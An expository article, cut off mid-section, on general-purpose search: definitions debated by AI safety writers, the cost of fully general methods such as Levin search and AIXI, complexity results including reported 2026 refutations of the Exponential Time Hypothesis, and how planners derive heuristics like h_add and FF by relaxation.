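# General-purpose search as a model of how capable optimisers find plans

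## What general-purpose search is

General-purpose search is the part of problem-solving that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that should achieve it. People do this routinely, and route planners and chess programs do narrower versions of it. AI safety researchers are interested in it because a machine that did it well would be powerful in almost any setting, and they disagree about whether current training methods produce such a machine.

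John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, illustrates the parts of general-purpose search with how a person might plan a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around town but the person's calendar is tight, so they look for a free slot first and leave the choice of store for later. Once they find a slot, they can choose a store close to wherever they will be just before or after it. They then notice that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot late in the day.

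The goal specification here is the description of success, which is food in the kitchen and nothing melted. The person's knowledge of the town, the calendar and ice cream is a world model, meaning whatever a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. The search is the reasoning that uses both to produce a plan, such as "Thursday after work, the store by the station". Driving there is execution. Wentworth also counts gathering information, updating the model and noticing that a plan needs to change as parts of problem-solving, but general-purpose search doesn't include them. Even a well-reasoned plan can fail if the person is wrong about the store's opening hours.

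AI textbooks make the same division more formally. The chapter *Solving Problems by Searching*, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, follows a tourist driving through Romania. A state describes the situation without irrelevant detail, so it includes the tourist being in Arad but leaves out the car radio. The world model is a function RESULT(s, a), which gives the state that follows from taking action a in state s. A goal test picks out the states that count as success, here only Bucharest, and a cost function assigns a number to each step. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that passes the goal test, and the best plan has the lowest total cost. On the book's map, the route through Sibiu and Fagaras is 450 kilometres and the route through Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti is 418, so the second is the better plan even though it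 passes through more towns.

The tourist can work all this out from the map without starting the engine. *Problem Solving as Search*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, centres on this kind of planning, in which the agent searches its representation of the world for a sequence of actions before it has to act. Outside textbooks, plans are usually less detailed than a full sequence of actions. The grocery plan fixes a time and a place but leaves the choice of traffic lane for later.

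### Goal in, plan out

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal specification from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He deliberately leaves the method open. He wrote the post after finding that other researchers, on hearing "search", pictured what he calls babble and prune, which means producing whole candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones, and repeating. The grocery shopper does very little of that. The shopper works with constraints that each rule out most of the possibilities at once, rather than listing every store paired with every free hour. Scoring consequences is still part of the definition, but as a way to check whether the process works, by comparing the plan it returns with the goal specification it was given.

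Because the goal is an input, such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can plan for a new goal when only the goal specification changes. For example, A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point on its map. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay on how to look for search inside neural networks, argues that a search must receive its target as an input to be general, because a process with one built-in target could not serve a broad range of problems.

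Alex Turner, commenting on Wentworth's post, asked why he didn't call the thing general-purpose planning. Wentworth wanted the association with algorithms like A*, which don't babble whole routes either. (Turner conceded that "planning" carries baggage of its own.)

### Comparing candidates

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" more narrowly, to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one. On this definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. The idea comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which divides optimisation into selection and control.

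Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try any member of a space of possibilities, get feedback on its quality and try again, and only the final choice counts. A control process runs only once. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, using its sensors to adjust its course, and every adjustment counts and changes what it can do next. Many systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller because it has only one actual game to play, but it picks each move by evaluating many possible moves internally. This selection happens in the program's model of the game, so it can only be as good as the model's predictions. Demski tried several formal criteria for the distinction, found counterexamples or unclear cases for each, and wondered whether it separates ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system.

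Five familiar procedures show where the broad and narrow definitions differ. Gaussian elimination, one of the five, is the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations by combining them until each unknown stands alone. Gradient descent, another, is used to train neural networks. It adjusts a set of numbers step by step in whatever direction most improves a score.

| Procedure | Broad definition: goal in, plan out | Narrow definition: compares candidates |
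|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No, because it holds answers to a limited set of problems | No, because it evaluates nothing |
| Thermostat | No, because it has one kind of goal and returns an action, not a plan | No; Vendrov's standard example of non-search |
| Gaussian elimination | Borderline: any system of linear equations, and nothing else | No, because it computes the answer directly |
| Gradient descent | Yes, for a very wide class of objectives | Yes, if it runs for many steps |
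| A* | Yes, for any start and end point | Yes, because it weighs many partial routes |

Even where the verdicts agree, the reasons differ. Vendrov counts evaluations. Gradient descent on a realistic problem can require millions of them, but five steps would hardly qualify. Wentworth, replying under Vendrov's post, argued that gradient descent improves almost entirely because the gradient gives the direction of improvement, not because it checks candidates.

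Vendrov and Wentworth disagree about whether Gaussian elimination is search. Vendrov finds it strange to apply the term to a method that goes straight to the optimum, while Wentworth more or less accepts doing so, since he treats search and a narrow notion of optimisation as almost the same thing. Their more important disagreement is about people. Vendrov estimates that a human problem-solver directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and relies on abstraction and analogy for the rest, which makes human planning "not very search-like". Wentworth considers human planning the leading example of search. So an argument that training won't produce a process that evaluates millions of candidates doesn't show that it won't produce the shopper's kind of reasoning.

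A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that the broad definition includes lookup tables and, as far as they could tell, every way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, and that AI researchers have historically used "search" in this sense. This answers the objection about lookup tables well enough, because a table that covered a wide range of problems would be too large to store. By Russell and Norvig's count, a sliding-tile puzzle on a five-by-five board has around 10^25 states, and a table would need an entry for each state and a new set of entries for each target arrangement. A system that can solve that many problems must therefore compute its answers.

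The reply works less well for Gaussian elimination, because "fairly broad" has no threshold and linear equations arise in so many problems. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Wentworth's post, suggested keeping the word for processes that weigh proposals, even if they weigh only one. This would exclude inverting a matrix but include a mathematician who recognises a least-squares problem, recalls matrix inversion, judges that it will work and applies it, because the mathematician could have rejected it. That's a reasonable repair, but the broad definition is still usable with a vague boundary, because people handle goals that are much more varied than linear equations.

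### Two senses of "heuristic"

"Heuristic" causes nearly as much confusion as "search". In work on search algorithms, it means an estimate. Poole and Mackworth's *Heuristic Search* defines a heuristic function h(n) that takes a point n in the search and returns a non-negative number, the estimated cost of getting from n to the goal. For the tourist in Romania, h(n) could be the straight-line distance from a town to Bucharest. "Guiding heuristic" is a good name for this estimate because it ranks the towns so that the algorithm can examine the promising ones first, though it doesn't give the route.

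People who study the insides of neural networks often use "heuristic" in a quite different sense. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers, and no general subtraction procedure. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, the correct answer, and their effects add up. In Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the performance, and the researchers could match 91 per cent of the top neurons to a recognisable pattern. The paper calls the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

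Each of these neurons is a learned rule, which links a situation directly to an answer or action without comparing plans. A guiding heuristic instead produces a number that is useful only to a search. Saying that a network "runs on heuristics" could therefore mean that it searches with good guidance, or that it doesn't search at all.

A policy network is a neural network that maps a situation to preferences over actions. For example, the networks that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* output a probability for each available move, given the observations so far. Such outputs are compatible with search, although one would naively expect a policy network to contain learned rules. A program can act on the preferences directly or use them to decide which moves a search should examine first, and the computation that produces them might itself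 contain a search.

### How the difference shows in behaviour

Guez and colleagues chose to measure planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly, merely because of how the network works inside.

One effect of general-purpose search is competence on new problems. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) contrasts direct optimisation, which works out a response to each situation as it arises, with amortised optimisation, which learns a function from problems to solutions by training on many solved cases. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that only generalises from examples needs millions of games. On unfamiliar problems, a direct optimiser is limited by computing time and an amortised one by how far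 its learned function generalises. Millidge notes that people do both, running on autopilot when a task is familiar or their attention is occupied, and planning when the task is new and hard.

Guez and colleagues tested for this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They trained their networks on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the larger network's performance dropped by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5 per cent, against 34 per cent for an earlier design built to simulate future moves. This result is impressive but only suggestive, because rules can also work beyond the examples they were learned from when they combine well, as the arithmetic neurons do.

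Giving an agent extra thinking time is a sharper test of whether it searches. A search can use the extra time, while a stored link from situation to action gives the same answer however long it has. Guez and colleagues forced their trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation on an unchanged picture. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent, and a simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same effect in an agent of the same design, with up to five forced steps on medium and hard levels. A gain like this would also appear if the network settled on one plan by repeatedly adjusting it, without ever comparing it with another. That would still count as search in Wentworth's sense if the goals were varied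 enough, but hardly in Vendrov's.

The most direct test of retargetability is how an agent responds when its goal changes. Poole and Mackworth observe in *Searching for Solutions* that an agent programmed for a fixed set of goals would not adapt if the goals changed. Psychologists have long run a version of this test on animals. *Investigating habits*, a review, describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, it delivered nothing. They therefore could not learn at that point that pressing led to something nasty, so any drop in pressing had to come from what they already knew about the lever and its outcome. Animals with only moderate training pressed less, whereas a habit, which links the lever directly to the act of pressing, should have persisted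 even though the reward had been spoiled.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler method. Before the test, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing the lever in training or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it had earned them.

The equivalent test for a machine is to change the goal specification without changing anything else or allowing further training. A search should return a new plan at once, while rules tied to the old goal will keep producing behaviour that suited it. But engineers can train a policy network with the goal as one of its inputs. Such a network will look retargetable across the range of goals it practised, so only goals well outside that range can distinguish it from a search.

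A system can do well on some of these measures without being a general-purpose search. The Sokoban agents can handle new levels and benefit from extra time to compute. The marked squares are in different places in each level, but the task is always to cover them with boxes. Guez and colleagues describe what the networks learned as an approximate planning algorithm tailored to its domain.

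## What a fully general search costs

It is easy to describe a process that would solve any problem given enough time, and computer scientists have known of several for decades. Whether such a process matters depends on how much time it needs. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this is more than a practical detail, because the time and memory a computation needs bear on what knowledge, rationality and intelligence are. General-purpose search is a good example in support of his view, because the methods that work on every problem need too much computation for anyone to run.

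The simplest fully general method is exhaustive search, which lists every plan and checks each one against the goal specification. With b choices at each of d steps there are b^d plans, so 10 choices and 20 steps give 10^20. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. In Sokoban the player has at most four moves at any moment, so there are up to about 10^60 sequences of a hundred moves.

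Many of those sequences lead to the same state, and a program that records the states it has reached can avoid exploring them twice. The work then depends on the number of states instead of the number of plans, but the number of states also grows exponentially. If n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2^n possible states, or about 10^30 for a hundred facts.

### Running every program

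Exhaustive search tries plans one at a time, even when a short calculation would produce the right one. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that searches through the calculations instead. It needs a check that recognises a correct solution to the problem, and it works in rounds. In round k, it takes every program p whose length l(p) is at most k bits, runs it from the beginning for 2^(k − l(p)) steps, and checks its output. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. The search stops at the first output that passes the check.

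Each program's share of a round is therefore about 2^(−l(p)). Levin's method uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. In any such code these shares add up to at most 1, so round k takes at most 2^k steps. Suppose some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first round where 2^k is at least t × 2^l, and all the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × t × 2^l steps in total. This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search takes at most a small constant times the smallest value of t × 2^l among them.

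This guarantee holds for every program, including those that no one has thought of, and the multiplier stays the same however large the problem becomes. Levin's search is therefore within a constant factor of the fastest method that could exist. But the multiplier is enormous, and it doubles with each extra bit of program length. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text, it is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If that program would take a microsecond, the guaranteed limit on the search is about 4 × 10^16 years, or about three million times the age of the universe.

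The method depends on the check because almost all programs print rubbish, and only the check can pick out the right answer. For the tourist in Romania, adding up distances can confirm that a route reaches Bucharest in under 420 kilometres. Confirming that the route is the shortest requires either comparing it with the alternatives or proving that none is shorter. For plans in the real world, the check is also only as reliable as the world model it uses.

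In 2002, Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid the check for problems with an exact mathematical definition. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and runs within some time limit, and it spends most of its time running the fastest program with such a proof. This reduces the multiplier to about 5 but adds a fixed delay while the algorithm looks for proofs. That delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

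Levin's search starts from a stated problem, whereas Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent introduced in 2000, also covers an agent that doesn't know what world it is in and must learn a model of it while searching for a plan. The definition takes every program that could have generated the agent's observations so far and weights each by 2^(−length), so simpler worlds count for more. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across those worlds, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. No computer can run AIXI, because calculating the weights exactly would require knowing which programs ever produce an output. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle, limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps per decision. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, so Levin's multiplier applies to every action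 the agent takes.

### No free lunch

Both methods favour short programs. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that without some preference of this kind, no search method is better than any other. They consider a finite set of candidates and an objective function that gives each candidate one of a finite number of scores. The only information a search method gets about the function is the scores of the candidates it has tried, and it never tries the same one twice. Every search method does equally well after any given number of trials when the results are averaged over all possible objective functions.

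With three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. Any method that tries two candidates will find a 1 on six of the eight. If A scores 0, B and C each score 1 in half of the remaining functions, so no rule for choosing between them can help. The same reasoning applies at any size, so a method that moves towards high scores does no better on average, across all possible functions, than one that moves away from them.

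All of this depends on averaging over all objective functions with equal weight. If each candidate consists of a hundred yes-or-no choices and the only scores are 0 and 1, there are 2^(2^100) functions. Nearly all of them are patternless, and the shortest description of a typical one is about as long as its full table of 2^100 scores. That is more than all the world's computers could store, so nobody could even state such a problem. Real problems have goal specifications that fit on a few pages, and they come from a world where similar plans usually have similar results. For example, leaving for the grocery store a minute later rarely changes how the trip turns out.

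Schumacher, Vose and Whitley made the condition exact in 2001, showing that search methods perform equally well on average over a smaller set of functions only if the set contains every reshuffling of every function in it. For shopping trips, this would mean that for each town where nearby stores are convenient, there is another, equally likely, where convenience is assigned to stores at random. The theorem also leaves out most of the information a planner has. For example, the tourist can see on a map that a road leads away from Bucharest before trying it.

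The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a search method that beats blind trial on every possible problem. A method that does better than average on the problems people meet must do worse on others, and its advantage comes from how well it fits the problems people meet. The theorem is still compatible with general-purpose search as a process that works for a broad range of goals.

### Planning is hard even with a full description

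Even with a complete and accurate description of the world, planning is very hard in the worst case. Researchers have studied this most closely for STRIPS, a notation for planning problems from 1971. A STRIPS problem describes each state as a set of facts, and its goal is also a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

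PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially (as n² or n³, say) with the size of the problem. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, though no one has proved it. Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so thirty discs need over a billion moves.

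Sokoban is PSPACE-complete too. Joseph Culberson proved this in 1997 by designing warehouses where pushing boxes reproduces the steps of a computer with limited memory, so that the player can finish the level only if the computer's calculation ends in the right way. This is consistent with the success of the agents that Guez and colleagues trained, because their levels were small and the boxes weren't arranged to carry out a calculation. Completeness results concern the hardest cases as problems grow, and Bylander also found restrictions that make planning easy. For example, if actions can only make facts true and never require a fact to be false, a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists. Dropping the effects that make facts false, to reach this easy case, is one form of relaxation.

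### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Planning becomes somewhat easier if the planner looks only for plans up to a modest fixed length. The problem then falls within NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed how to turn such a problem into a logical formula, so that any way of making the formula true gives a plan. A fast general method for solving these formulas would therefore also find plans quickly.

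The standard version of the formula problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three conditions, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether the n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one condition satisfied. Trying all 2^n assignments always works, and researchers have brought the time down to roughly 1.31^n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that faster algorithms can only lower the base of this exponential. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

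The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. (Here o(n) means a quantity that grows more slowly than n.) In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), ignoring a polynomial factor. That algorithm counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist. Simpler arguments soon followed. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

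The exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough, but its ratio to n shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the formula gives no saving over 2^n at 65,536 variables, and the exponent is still three quarters of n at 2^64 variables.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms. For 3-SAT in general, the original version of Anthropic's algorithm needs about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables. Better engineering won't bring the threshold down to a practical size, because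 Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. Both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant to be run.

The refutation matters more for theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm, and those results have lost their support, though Fortnow notes that this doesn't make them false. Many of them survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) bases them on a 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, since their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. One of the results concerns deciding whether a flat road network has a tour that visits every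 junction exactly once. The refuted hypothesis ruled out doing this in time 2^(o(√n)), and the 1990 conjecture rules out 2^(n^(0.5−ε)), which is just as useful a bound for most purposes.

The new algorithms also don't speed up search problems generally. The best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of n cities, takes roughly 2^n steps. The problem can be rewritten as a formula with a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, but that already makes n² variables, and even the improved exponent for n² variables is far larger than n. Fortnow points out that speeding up every problem in NP this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^(o(1))), and the new ones are far slower than that. The PSPACE-completeness of STRIPS and Sokoban did not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds.

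In early December 2026 it was still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P equals NP, Levin's search already solves every formula that has a solution in polynomial time, though that time is multiplied by 2^length. Recent evidence suggests that P does not equal NP. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that complexity theorists have regarded the VP versus VNP problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

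### Structure that real problems share

Engineers have nevertheless been solving formulas with millions of variables for years. Most of their programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses values for the variables one by one and follows up the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses were responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In a formula that describes a circuit or a timetable, a contradiction often depends on only a few variables, so a single new clause can remove an enormous number of assignments. Learned clauses usually rule out much less in random formulas, and some of these with only several hundred variables are too hard for the same programs. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis will ever beat clause learning in practice.

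In the same post, Fortnow asks what a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. Code-breaking is an exception because cryptographers design their problems to have no structure that a search could use. Nobody designs problems like planning a trip or checking a circuit to resist search. Most facts have no bearing on most decisions, and the same few limits on time, money and distance recur from one goal to the next. A useful general-purpose search has to exploit regularities like these, and to remain general it has to find them in problems it has never seen.

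## How guiding heuristics can be derived from the problem itself

The straight-line distance to Bucharest helps a tourist choose between roads, but it's no use for scheduling a meeting. Most guiding heuristics are specialised in this way, and a search without one must deal with the full b^d growth in the number of plans. A general search therefore seems to need a different heuristic for each kind of problem, including new ones. Planning researchers addressed this by writing programs that derive a heuristic from the statement of the problem.

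### What A* does with a heuristic

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* in 1968. The algorithm keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored from. For each place n it records g(n), the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n. It adds h(n), the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The sum,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

estimates the cost of the best complete route through n. A* repeatedly takes the place with the lowest f off the list and expands it, which means adding its neighbours to the list. It stops when the place it takes off is the goal.

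A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance, and with an admissible heuristic A* always returns a shortest route. To see why, suppose that on the Romanian map A* has found the 450-kilometre route through Fagaras, so Bucharest is on its list with f = 450 + 0. The shortest route, at 418 kilometres, goes through Pitesti, which is also on the list. Since h doesn't overestimate the distance from Pitesti to Bucharest, f for Pitesti is at most 418. A* therefore expands Pitesti before Bucharest and finds the shorter route before it can stop. The same argument works on any map, because until A* finishes, its list contains some place on a shortest route that it has reached by the shortest path.

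Checking directly that a heuristic h is admissible would require knowing the true remaining cost from every state. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) instead checks one step at a time. If h is zero at every goal and no step lowers h by more than the step costs, then h at the start of a plan can't exceed the cost of the whole plan.

### A small maze

In this maze, the player starts at S and wants to reach G. Each move goes one square up, down, left or right and adds 1 to the length of the path. The squares marked # are walls.

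```
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . S . # G .
. . . . # . .
. . . . . . .
```

The shortest route takes five moves: right, up, right, right, down. With h = 0 everywhere, f is the distance travelled, so A* spreads out evenly from S. It expands every square within four moves of S, 24 of the 33 open squares, before it reaches G.

Without walls, the distance from any square to G would be the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. The following A* search uses that number as h. When two squares have the same f, it takes the one with the lower h, and if those are also equal, the one lower in the maze.

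| Order | Square | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Right of S | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Below square 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | Above square 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Above the wall | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | Above G | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stop | G | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A* now expands six squares instead of 24, and only the third is wasted. The saving depends on how misleading the estimate is. If the wall continued up to the top edge, the player would have to go underneath it, and the shortest route would take seven moves. The search would again expand 24 squares with h = 0. It would expand 11 with the wall-free distance, because it would keep expanding squares that lead towards the wall.

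### Relaxation

The wall-free distance came from dropping one rule of the maze and solving the easier problem that remained. This method, called relaxation, works for any problem with a formal list of constraints. A program drops some of the constraints, finds the lowest-cost solution to the easier problem from the current state, and uses that solution's cost as h. Every solution to the original problem also solves the easier one, so h can't exceed the lowest cost of solving the original. The heuristic is therefore admissible, without a separate proof for each new problem.

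In sliding-tile puzzles, the quality of the heuristic depends on which constraints are dropped. A tile may move from one square to another if the squares are adjacent and the second is empty. If the second square need not be empty, tiles can slide over one another, and the minimum number of moves is the sum of each tile's distance from its place. If the squares need not be adjacent either, each misplaced tile can reach its place in one move, so the minimum is the number of misplaced tiles. The sum of distances guides A* better because it is at least as large as the number of misplaced tiles and never exceeds the number of moves the real puzzle requires.

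Keeping more constraints makes the estimate more accurate but harder to compute. A program that drops no constraints gets a perfect h, but only by solving the original problem, which the heuristic was meant to make easier. Dropping every constraint gives h = 0. The grocery shopper uses relaxation more loosely, since starting with only the calendar narrows down the options instead of producing a number.

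### Delete relaxation and h_add

A delete is an effect of a STRIPS action that makes a fact false. Delete relaxation removes all the deletes from a problem, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. In the relaxed problem, a driver who goes to the shop is also still at home, and money stays in the wallet after it is spent. A program can make this change to any STRIPS problem without knowing what the facts mean.

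Deciding whether the relaxed problem has a plan is easy, as Bylander showed, but finding the cheapest relaxed plan is not. Betz and Helmert (2009) note that computing its exact cost is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, and that the usual approximations can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor. One of these approximations is the additive heuristic, h_add, which Keyder and Geffner (2008) give as a recursion. It assigns a cost to each fact p:

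- h(p) = 0 if p is already true;
- otherwise h(p) = the minimum, over all actions a that make p true, of cost(a) + the sum of h(q) over the preconditions q of a.

The estimate for the whole state is the sum of h(p) over the facts in the goal. To compute it, a program sets h(p) to infinity for every fact p that isn't yet true, then applies the rule repeatedly until no value changes. If h(p) stays infinite for a goal fact, no plan can reach that fact even under the relaxed rules, so the search can discard the state.

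An example problem has three facts, all false at the start: being at the shop, having bread and having milk. The goal is to have both bread and milk. Driving to the shop has no preconditions, and buying either item requires being at the shop. Each action has a cost of 1.

- h(at shop) = 1
- h(bread) = 1 + h(at shop) = 2
- h(milk) = 1 + h(at shop) = 2
- h_add = h(bread) + h(milk) = 4

The real plan has three actions, because one drive is enough for both purchases. The recursion counts the drive twice, as though each item needed its own trip. The error grows when goals share high-cost steps. If the drive cost 20 and there were ten items on the list, h_add would be 210 and the real cost 30. So h_add isn't admissible, even though the relaxation it is based on can never raise the cost of solving a problem.

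Replacing the sums with maximums gives another heuristic, h_max, which is admissible but, as Keyder and Geffner note, less informative. In the version where every action costs 1, h_max gives 2, the cost of the more expensive item alone, and it would still give 2 if the list had a hundred items.

Delete relaxation also overlooks actions needed to restore a fact that an earlier action deleted. Suppose the goal includes being at home, where the shopper starts. The real plan now needs a fourth action, the drive back, but in the relaxed problem the shopper still counts as being at home after driving away, so the shortest relaxed plan still has three actions. h_add gives the correct estimate of 4 only because it counts the drive to the shop twice, which happens to offset the missing drive home.

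### HSP and FF

The planner HSP used such estimates and held its own against the leading methods of the time in a 1998 planning contest. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, contrast it with the specialised programs that solve Rubik's Cube or the 24-tile sliding puzzle. HSP had one language for stating problems and one mechanism for extracting a heuristic from the statement, so nobody had to write new guidance for each new problem.

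Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's planner FF (Fast-Forward) avoids the double counting in the shopping example. It uses the fact costs to construct a relaxed plan, which may not be the shortest, and counts the plan's actions. The plan is to drive, buy bread and buy milk, so the estimate is 3. *The FF Planning System* (2001) reports that FF was the most successful automatic planner at the 2000 competition.

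Planners that use these heuristics often don't guarantee an optimal plan. A common choice is greedy best-first search, which ignores g and always expands the state with the lowest h. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) ran this search with a range of heuristics on 720 problems from a 2023 competition, allowing 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each.

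| Heuristic | Problems solved, of 720 |
|---|---|
| None (blind search) | 116 |
| h_max | 153 |
| Exact cost of the cheapest relaxed plan | 214 |
| Number of unmet goals | 334 |
| FF | 350 |
| h_add | 352 |

The exact relaxed cost did much worse than h_add, which approximates it, and the search using it ran out of time on nearly half the problems. An estimate that is slow to compute for each state can take more time than it saves. Gestrin and Seipp also point out that greedy search puts admissible heuristics at a disadvantage. Another result weakens the case for relaxation more. Counting unmet goals solved 334 problems, only 18 fewer than h_add, so very crude guidance was enough to get most of the improvement over blind search on this benchmark.

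### How well h_add ranks difficulty

A more direct way to judge an estimate is to compare it with the true length of the shortest plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi did this for three domains, which are families of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions. The domains were Blocksworld, in which the planner restacks blocks, Logistics, in which it delivers packages, and a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names for all its facts and actions.

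They measured how closely each method's ranking of the problems correlated with the ranking by plan length, with 1 being a perfect match. The mean correlation was 0.931 for h_add. A regression on 28 simple features, such as the numbers of objects and goals, scored 0.707. A neural network they had built for this purpose, which looks up similar solved problems from other domains, scored only 0.400. The meaningless names made no difference to h_add, which scored 0.923 on that domain, because its calculation uses only the links between actions and facts.

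The problems were small, with two to nine objects and shortest plans of at most 12 steps. The researchers found the true lengths by breadth-first search and left out any problem the search couldn't solve within 5,000 states, so the hardest problems were the most likely to be missing. Their version of h_add also differs slightly from the recursion, because it adds up the costs of the goals but counts only the highest-cost precondition of each action.

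Counting unmet goals again did well, with a mean of 0.802, and tied with h_add on Logistics. The comparison with the neural network is weak evidence against learned heuristics in general, because the network was trained on solved examples from only three other domains. Its input also lacked the full list of available actions, which h_add uses. The result supports the narrower point that a problem's statement contains much information about how far away the goal is, and that a fixed procedure can extract it without training.

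### Heuristics written by language models

Delete relaxation fails when the constraint it drops is the one that makes the problem hard. In Spanner, another competition domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners, and must tighten the nuts on a gate at the far end. Each spanner works only once. In the relaxed problem a spanner never wears out, so one is enough for any number of nuts, and the heuristic doesn't penalise walking past a spanner that the plan will need.

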